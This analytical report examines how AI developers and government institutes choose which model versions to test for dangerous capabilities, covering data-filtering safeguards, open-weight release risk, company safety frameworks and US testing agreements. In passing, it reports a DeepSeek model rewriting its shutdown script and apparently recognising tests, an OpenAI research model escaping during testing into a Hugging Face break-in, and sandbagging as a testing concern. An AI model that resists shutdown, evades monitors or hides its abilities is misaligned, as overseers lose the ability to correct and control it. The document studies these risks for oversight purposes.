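Several teams have tried to build such safeguards. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and most methods for removing knowledge after pretraining fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. One version of the filter removed all of these, and another used a second AI model to select which flagged documents to drop from the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

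The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on the threat-related questions. They substantially resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it, over ten times as much as the earlier methods could withstand. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly broke the strongest of those methods but did not affect the filtered models, so a user is unlikely to undo this safeguard by accident.

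Ten thousand steps of training use 300 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of the model's original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single training run of this kind costs about $50. The attacker in OpenAI's study could afford thousands of such runs. Finding suitable text and knowing how to run the training may be bigger obstacles than the price.

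Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on a different kind of model, which learns from the sequences of proteins instead of from text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, and the damage to the models' performance on such proteins grew with the size of the model. Then they trained the models on the missing sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size:

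| Parameters | Computation to recover (billion billion operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost of undoing the filter rises faster than the size of the model, which is encouraging for large models, but it starts very low. If the trend continued, the cost for a model with 300 billion parameters would be very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. Nobody has tested this, and protein models may be a poor guide to language models, but a serious attacker could easily afford even the upper figure.

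The newest result, from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), is stronger. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and, during pretraining, also deliberately trained the model to predict the unwanted text badly, using medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. To match an unfiltered model's predictions at 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training as with filtering alone. The $50 attack above would cost about $1,000 if the same multiple applied. The method also harms some knowledge the developer wants to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

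Filtering can also fail without further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A separate defence applied after pretraining blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information. The researchers add that the model may not help much when the information is easy to find, because a person could search for it without the model.

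Halving the biology data is not enough. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such cut. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A model without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses can still be useful to nearly everyone, but finding a software flaw takes largely the same skills as fixing one.

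Testers can underestimate a filtered model. Its base model and helpful-only version both score low, and it has little to refuse. These results are correct, but they don't show what the model could do after $50 of training on the missing text. A worst-case test of a filtered model therefore has to include an attempt to restore the knowledge.

### Counting only the added risk

Developers of open-weight models often argue that a release should be judged by the risk it adds, often called its marginal risk. If people can already download a model that is just as good at virology, they argue, withholding M protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. The *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right way to assess openness, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing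 each release with existing tools and proprietary models.

The argument is sound for a single release of a model that is no better than its rivals, but it can fail when every developer uses it. Suppose the threshold on a test is 60% and the best open-weight model scores 45%. Five companies in turn each release a model 3 points better than the last, and each correctly reports that it has added very little, but the fifth model reaches the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warned in the gpt-oss study itself that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, and said that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well.

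Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a 3-point gain could easily look like no difference. A developer that compares its model with the latest rival will keep missing gains of this size. It could instead compare M with a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model from a year earlier, and check M's worst version against the threshold.

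A comparison with a closed model justifies an open release less well than a comparison with another open model, because a closed model's provider can still block requests and close accounts. OpenAI used helpful-only o3 to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model through jailbreaks. That treats o3's safeguards as having no effect, which raises the baseline and makes the added risk of an open release look smaller than it is.

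Capability scores can also miss part of what a release adds. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. The company also considered whether its model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing capabilities easier to misuse.

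A defender of the added-risk argument could reply that an absolute threshold is pointless once someone else has crossed it. If a rival's open-weight model already scores 65%, holding back M at 62% achieves little, provided that the rival's model is as easy to run and adapt. But the first developer to cross the threshold can't use this argument, and a developer has to know where the threshold is to find out whether it would be first.

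Being first also matters because delay gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws using closed models. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, an open-weight model with cyber abilities like Astra's could appear between about March and September 2027.

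Security teams already have a lot to fix. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also takes the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working. If those teams keep up, releasing the same weights in a year could add less risk.

### How developers tested open models in 2026

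In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found little public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The evidence in 2026 is more mixed.

Thinking Machines Lab came closest to the gpt-oss approach with Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that it released on July 15. It ran internal tests, carried out a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

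Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion because Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the dangerous-capability results only in words. It includes a table of scores on refusal benchmarks, where Inkling refused most harmful requests, but for an open-weight model these scores matter less than the dangerous-capability results. The card also mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which are similar to helpful-only versions.

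DeepSeek instead commissioned an outside assessment from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in November. Concordia AI designed and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the previous version, two other Chinese models and GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's model was below the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas of risk examined. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

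Its safeguards were weaker than these results might suggest. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The extra guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails out. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

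Concordia AI tested the model through an API. This is a reasonable way to test a hosted product, and removing the outer guardrails brings it closer to what a downloader would have. But testers who can't change the weights can't build the most dangerous version. The finding that DeepSeek's model is less capable than its rivals therefore applies only to the model as DeepSeek trained it, and a specialised copy could narrow the gap.

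Meta reported in April that it had tested its closed model Muse Spark both before and after applying protections. In August it announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). Testing before protections is a good start for an open release, but it doesn't measure what the model can do after outsiders train it further.

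Thinking Machines Lab has since changed the order in which it releases and tests. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on November 5, announced the company's next model, which was available at first only through its Tinker service. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. During that week, customers could fine-tune the model but not download the results, so the company could still have withdrawn it if a tester or customer had produced something alarming. But a week is very little time to try to build the most dangerous version of a model with 594 billion parameters, and the company had already told customers when to expect the weights.

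## How company safety frameworks define the model to be tested

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. One edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Companies typically plan to test their models during training, before deployment and after deployment.

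A framework's wording determines which tests count. If M's developer promises only to "test M before release", it can keep that promise by testing a release candidate that refuses most of the questions, or a checkpoint from two months earlier. The frameworks are also voluntary, and companies often rewrite them. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy up to May 2026, four of them from that year.

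### Refusals, tools and fine-tuning

Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that capability tests should use a model that rarely refuses. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, required testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore to test it without safety training that could hide its abilities. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse.

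The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may require a separate variant. OpenAI gives no figure for "negligible".

OpenAI's testers also have to use the most capable settings and the best harness available, because they aim to approximate what a particular kind of attacker could get from the model. For GPT-5.5, that would include the extra computation Pro customers get. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to bring out a model's abilities. If a model might be sandbagging, testers must either find a way to overcome it or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

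The companies differ more on fine-tuning. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test models that it had fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse in question. The second framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how to test a model whose weights OpenAI plans to publish. This is reasonable for a model that only OpenAI can train, but it does not cover theft of the weights and falls short of what Adler wanted.

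Microsoft made the broader promise in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025. Its testers' efforts include fine-tuning a model to improve the very capability they are measuring, whether or not Microsoft plans to publish the weights. They are supposed to match their resources to those of the attackers they have in mind. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a different document with the same title.)

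xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different approach in August 2025. Its framework lists capability benchmarks such as WMDP, but one of its numerical limits for release concerns how the finished system behaves: it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. M could know how to produce a dangerous virus and still pass. The limit is also less strict than it looks if attackers can keep trying. With a 5% chance of an answer each time, someone who rephrased a request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts were independent.

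Meta's February 2025 framework set its thresholds by outcome. A model reached the highest level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the result depended on what other tools people already had. The same version of M could be above the threshold in January and below it in June if a rival released something similar in between.

### Which systems OpenAI has to test

A framework also has to settle which models and updates need testing at all. OpenAI's second version applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already documented safeguards against the risks at that level. Its examples cover much more than new flagship models:

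| System | Does the framework cover it? |
|---|---|
| A frontier model that OpenAI plans to release | Yes |
| An agent that only staff use | Yes, if it substantially advances the capability frontier |
| An existing model that OpenAI opens to fine-tuning or whose weights it publishes | Yes, if the earlier reports on it no longer reasonably apply |
| An incremental update or a distilled model | Only if its capabilities rise significantly and unexpectedly |
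| A checkpoint of a model in training | Only if forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk before release |

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

The condition about existing safeguards avoids some repeated assessments. If M already has the biology safeguards required at the "High" level, a small update that improves its biology capabilities may not need a new assessment unless M could be approaching "Critical".

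The rule for updates is circular, though. The framework requires tests only for systems it covers, but OpenAI can't know that an update has made a model unexpectedly capable until somebody tests it. Under a footnote, fine-tuned, distilled or compressed versions of a model below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think that capability has risen significantly. A surprising score on an ordinary benchmark might provide that reason, but the evidence might also go unnoticed because nobody has looked for it.

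OpenAI already has a practical way to resolve this circularity. Its capability tests are either automated, with alarm levels set in advance, or "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and long sessions with experts. Every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a deep dive. OpenAI could run a few of the automated tests on every update to find out whether the update belonged in the framework, which would take far fewer resources than a deep dive.

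### From fixed intervals to judgement

Early frameworks tied tests to increases in effective compute. OpenAI promised to test at least once per doubling. Anthropic's first policy called for tests after every fourfold increase and also every three months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If a company increased its effective compute 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and DeepMind's two, not counting those required by the three-month rules.

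In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline because its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

More seriously, the same review disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

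The first policy had also included a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, which in principle was enough to cover a fourfold increase between tests. But the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on rough predictions. The lack of a reliable way to measure the buffer is a better argument for changing the policy than a three-day delay.

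Anthropic kept a numerical trigger in the next version. Before deciding whether to run a full set of tests, it briefly assessed whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in dangerous fields, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure those improvements. The policy required no further testing of a model that met neither condition, although the official in charge could still order it.

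AI models now improve more in six months than they did in 2024. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, they gain as much in about three months as they did in six on its original trend. A company that wanted no more growth between tests than Anthropic accepted in 2024 would have to test about every three months, the interval Anthropic had abandoned. METR's trend mainly reflects software tasks, though, and a company might reasonably test biology capabilities less often than hacking.

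Google DeepMind dropped its fixed numbers in February 2025, and version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, still had none. It plans to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that shows an exceptional jump in ability. Its "early warning evaluations" have an alert threshold, a score indicating that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, DeepMind can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

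Suppose M reaches a dangerous level at 60% on some test, and its developer expects gains of 4 points a month. With three months between tests, the alert threshold should be no higher than 48%. If gains rise to 6 points a month, the developer can lower the threshold to 42%, or keep it at 48% and test every two months. This method adapts to faster progress better than a fixed interval does, but someone has to notice the change in time. Outsiders can't check the arithmetic unless the developer publishes the growth rate it assumed.

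OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in 2025. The Preparedness Framework points out that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", and that OpenAI now releases better models more often. It therefore puts more weight on automated tests that staff can run quickly, with occasional in-depth assessments to check them. These changes are a good reason not to use computation as the only trigger for testing, but a weaker reason to have no fixed trigger, because a model that can improve quickly with little extra training needs more frequent checks.

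Microsoft runs broad capability benchmarks during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. It tests a model for particular dangers only if the benchmarks show that the model has reached the frontier. This schedule lets outsiders see clearly when testing should happen. But for a model like M, most reinforcement learning takes place between the end of pretraining and deployment, so a large jump in ability could go unmeasured for weeks.

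### Anthropic's Risk Reports

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports examine how a model might cause harm and what would prevent it, so they can be useful even if people cannot agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

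Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy extended this approach. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which estimate the risk across all its deployed models. If it releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last one, it has to explain how the new model changes the assessment. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the process for these updates.

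The main change for testers is that the policy no longer centers on one prescribed set of tests on one version of a model. A Risk Report can draw on results from several versions, along with evidence about safeguards and actual use. For example, it could combine a helpful-only model's biology score from six weeks before release with refusal tests of the deployed system. Readers can judge this evidence only if the report identifies which version produced each result.

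Anthropic's policy still sets a schedule, but it now applies to the reports. Each new report covers all the deployed models, which should stop a series of small updates from going unnoticed indefinitely. The schedule doesn't guarantee new tests, because Anthropic could reuse old scores in a report and argue that little has changed since. The report's conclusion would then depend on the same assumptions about capability growth as any other safety buffer.

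"Significantly more capable" is also harder to check than a fourfold increase in effective compute. If M's successor gains 15 points in hacking and nothing in biology, readers might disagree about whether it is significantly more capable. Anthropic added some outside scrutiny in version 3.2. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, can now request external reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the choice of reviewers.

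### When internal use counts

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy treated its own staff as users, so the safeguards it required for deployment covered internal use too. OpenAI's rules depended on the danger. For a model at the High level, the Preparedness Framework requires these safeguards:

| Danger | Protecting the weights | Before release | Before large-scale internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Safeguards against misuse | No specific requirement |
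| Cybersecurity | Yes | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a model that pursues its own goals |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development for all three dangers, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The entry for self-improvement is surprising, because a model speeds up AI research mainly when the company's own researchers use it. OpenAI's thresholds reflect this. A model reaches High if its effect, relative to 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

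No test of a checkpoint can measure that directly. The company has to use the model for research and watch how fast the work goes, so it finds out only after months of use. OpenAI can also call a model Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, which gives earlier warning but is harder to define. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is also hard to measure by testing a checkpoint. Since version 3.1, it has concerned AI that doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, so evidence from inside the company matters as much as any benchmark. Google DeepMind's version 3 extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with certain levels of skill in AI research.

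An internal model can also be dangerous without advancing the frontier. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, identifies the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in as a research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not plan to release it, so the framework's list didn't clearly cover it unless OpenAI counted it as a substantial advance or had forecast a severe risk during development.

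The model escaped while OpenAI was testing it, so a missing evaluation does not fully explain the failure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to the model because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A rule that covers only models the company expects to be dangerous will fail in the same way whenever the company underestimates a model.

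OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to OpenAI, Astra reached that level on September 1, 2026, before the revision was made. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided and would revise the framework to cover both training and deployment. It had also begun to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. That rule would probably have covered the model that escaped, although applying it still requires someone to estimate a model's capability.

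### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI has since published two descriptions of how it wants to manage models before release. Its September guidelines concern safety cases for training. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary, describes the process for starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run:

1. The training team explains in writing how it has reduced the risk of harmful behaviour, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it.
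2. A colleague from outside that team writes a "dissent report", which looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

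This kind of safety case is about a version of the model that does not exist yet. Suppose M has completed 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning and its team wants to continue to 10,000. The team can test the current checkpoint, but the danger comes from what M might become over the next 5,000 steps. R1-Zero showed that a model can improve a great deal during such a run, so a low score at step 5,000 would not be enough to make the case. Whoever writes the dissent report could ask how much similar runs had gained in their second half and whether the safeguards would hold if M gained more.

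How often a run must stop for another review therefore matters. If OpenAI reviews a ten-week run only at the start, the case will soon depend on a forecast, whereas a review every two weeks would mean forecasting no more than two weeks ahead. Continuous monitoring can reveal dangerous behaviour between reviews, but it may not reveal an ability that M has had no occasion to use.

The veto is a strong protection in principle because one worried leader can stop a run. Some of the reviewers are also responsible for the company's research progress, which could make them reluctant to use the veto. The guidelines try to offset this by holding the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety cases, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check them.

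OpenAI's November account covers the later steps. It divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move between stages. The table is based on the description by 日本時事新聞.

| Move | What changes | What OpenAI checks first |
|---|---|---|
| From research to internal use | Staff use the model for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Whether the model behaves as intended, including on replayed coding sessions, and whether monitors can easily spot misbehaviour |
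| From internal use to release | Many more people use the model, and some of them try to misuse it | A wider range of safety tests, plus any changes in behaviour that monitoring of internal use has revealed |

Before internal use, OpenAI also adds the same filters against misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Before release, it uses an automated system to attack its frontier models' safeguards and publishes a system card. It also gives its most capable models to outside testers.

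The tests before internal use mostly measure how a model behaves, so they need to be run on the version that staff will use, while the helpful-only version suits capability tests. A company whose framework approved only one version for testing would run one of these two kinds of test on the wrong version.

The move to internal use is a natural point for a review because it is easy to identify and the risk rises sharply then. Internal use also gives the company new evidence before release, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model in July.

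But research models can do a great deal before they reach that point, sometimes in more powerful configurations than customers get. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A capability test that gives a single agent a command line could greatly underestimate such a system. The best available product settings are good for testing what a customer could do, but the company also needs to test the configurations its own researchers use.

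For now, the 2025 version of the framework provides the formal capability thresholds, while the newer documents describe many of the checks during training and internal use. In September, OpenAI said it was still working on a new framework to codify its training practices and still putting the guidelines into effect. The November account describes OpenAI's current approach rather than a new framework, and the revision promised in August does not seem to have appeared by early December.

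### The wording compared

| Framework | Version tested | Elicitation | What triggers a test or review | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Without safety training that could hide abilities | At least basic fine-tuning; a realistic attacker's resources considered | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Safeguards covered staff |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Depends on the argument in the Risk Report | Depends on the argument in the Risk Report | Regular reports, and any "significantly more capable" release in between | Covered if an internal model adds significant risk |
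| OpenAI, first framework, December 2023 | Both with and without safeguards | Fine-tuning for the particular misuse | Every doubling of effective compute | Limits on developing the most dangerous models |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | A variant that almost never refuses | Best settings and harness; fine-tuning if OpenAI publishes the weights | A deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold | Major agents and some checkpoints |
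| OpenAI's additions, September and November 2026 | For behaviour tests, the version about to enter the next stage | Automated attacks on safeguards before a frontier release | Starting or continuing a training run, or moving to the next stage | A separate stage with its own review |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | The most powerful models, and any with an exceptional jump | Harnesses and other aids that users are likely to add | Regular tests with an alert threshold | Large-scale use of models with advanced AI research skills |

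### What the companies gave up

A company that relies on judgement can respond to changes that fall between fixed testing points, such as a new tool added before the next doubling or a sudden jump in the second month of a six-month interval. Companies can also spend more time on a model that worries them and less on one that has barely changed. In August, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

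The phrase "that we see" points to the main weakness of a risk-based rule. Companies test a model to find out how risky it is, but under this rule they need a rough answer before they decide how thoroughly to test. If M's developer wrongly believes that M is ordinary, it will run fewer tests and monitor M less, so it will have fewer chances to discover its mistake. A calendar or compute rule is crude, but it doesn't depend on the company's guess about risk.

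Outsiders have also lost a simple way to check whether a company has kept its word. Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because its policy had set a date. A test that is due when a model becomes "significantly more capable" has no set date, so a company can delay it for months and say that it did not consider the model different enough. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Anthropic's verdict on CB-2, the company's higher threshold for biological weapons.

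The companies' best reply is that precise rules can produce poor tests. Anthropic's experience supports this, since its testers would have met the deadline by handing in worse work. A company can also satisfy a fixed schedule by running the same outdated benchmark every three months. Since version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it. That permission matters to staff who want to argue for a pause, but it is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

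Some critics are more concerned with who makes the decisions than with how the framework is worded. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI employees decided how to test and supervise the models in the Hugging Face incident, and how soon to resume work on them. It argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI is ultimately accountable for those decisions, because the company made commitments to state attorneys general about decisions of this kind. A more precise framework would not settle this dispute, but it would give the nonprofit's safety committee a clearer standard for judging the employees' decisions.

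A company could keep most of the flexibility by setting a maximum interval as well. M's developer might promise to run a short set of automated tests on a low-refusal version at least every month, and the full set every three months or after a jump in scores on the short tests, whichever comes first. It could still test sooner if something looked wrong. If the full tests needed another three days, the developer could finish them late and publish the reason, as Anthropic did in 2024.

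## What government testing agreements cover

Government institutes also test many of the leading models, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies. The agreements are largely unpublished, so outsiders have to work out which versions they cover from press releases, an executive order and news reports.

| Arrangement | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, with OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2024 | Access to major new models before and after public release | The full terms, and what a later renegotiation changed |
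| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, from May 2026 | Tests before and after public release, with the option of classified settings | Which version each company must supply, and for how long |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The order | The capability threshold, and the framework that puts the order into practice |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Some results, and a general description of its access | The terms for each model, and often the exact version |

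### "Before release", "unreleased" and "under development"

US officials describe the models they test in three ways. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI's agreements allow tests of models "before they are publicly available". It also mentioned tests of leading models that "remain unreleased". The executive order refers to "model(s) under development".

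Suppose M's developer plans to give M to trusted partners on day 30 and to the public on day 60. Each phrase could then describe several versions.

| Phrase | What it establishes | Versions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Before they are publicly available" | The test took place before day 60 | A checkpoint, the release candidate, or a version that partners already use |
| "Remain unreleased" | The developer had not released the model when officials wrote the sentence | A model due out next week, a research model for staff only, or an abandoned project |
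| "Under development" | The developer was still working on the model | A checkpoint from any stage of training, or finished weights that still need filters |

The phrase "before release" is also ambiguous in practice. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a limited set of organisations in June 2026 and launched it publicly on July 9. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch. A government test on July 1 would have been "before release" for the public but not for the organisations that already had the model.

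### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A new flagship would count as major, but a company could reasonably have left out an update like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025. The agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests.

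On May 5, 2026, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that "previously announced partnerships" had new terms, to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the original agreements dated from Joe Biden's presidency. NIST probably meant the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the three new deals as the renegotiated ones. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic still have to provide access both before and after release.

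The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. Testers can therefore use secret information, such as details of military networks, without showing their questions to the company. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so these tests probably require a copy of the weights on a secure, approved computer. This copy can't change partway through testing, as a model behind a company's API can. But it goes out of date if the company keeps training, and it gives thieves another target. The Congressional Research Service has a similar concern about sensitive details of models accumulating in federal systems.

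### What "frequently" leaves open

According to NIST, developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". This is encouraging because refusals can hide much of what a model can do. Nextgov/FCW left out the word "frequently" and reported that CAISI "will study" such models.

"Frequently" describes how often companies have supplied a version with fewer safeguards, which they may not be required to do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and the word would fit if companies had supplied such a version for 20 of them or for 38. It would also fit if one company always did so and another never did, or if companies did so for hacking tests but not for biology tests.

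"Reduced safeguards" is a vaguer term than "removed safeguards". Both filters-off variants of GPT-6.2 Astra had reduced safeguards, for example, but only one answered enough of SecureBio's DNA-screening requests to show what the model could do. A single evaluation can also use more than one version of a model, as CAISI's test of GPT-5.5 did.

For each evaluation, CAISI could publish the date of the checkpoint, how often it refused requests, and whether the company trained it further afterwards. This would clear up most of the uncertainty without helping an attacker much.

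### Tests of Chinese models after release

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because it can download the files. Nextgov/FCW reports that before the May announcement, CAISI had examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and concluded that the model underperformed in areas including accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

Testing downloaded weights has some advantages. The version is fixed, other researchers can repeat the test on the same files, and CAISI can remove the model's refusals without asking anyone. But the test comes too late to affect the release. CAISI can still use the results to help agencies and businesses decide whether to adopt the model, and to warn defenders about what attackers now have.

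The finding about DeepSeek is mainly useful for the first of these purposes. A model that is inaccurate and poor value as released can still become more dangerous once someone fine-tunes it. To estimate that danger, CAISI would have to remove the model's refusals and train it further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

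1. ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet that designation;
2. give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides whether a model is covered. The director first consults officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The order doesn't name CAISI, though the head of NIST had a consulting role in designing the process.

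The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. An outside assessor could catch a faulty test or a poor harness, but it would need the developer to disclose what had changed after testing to tell whether the tested checkpoint resembled the released model.

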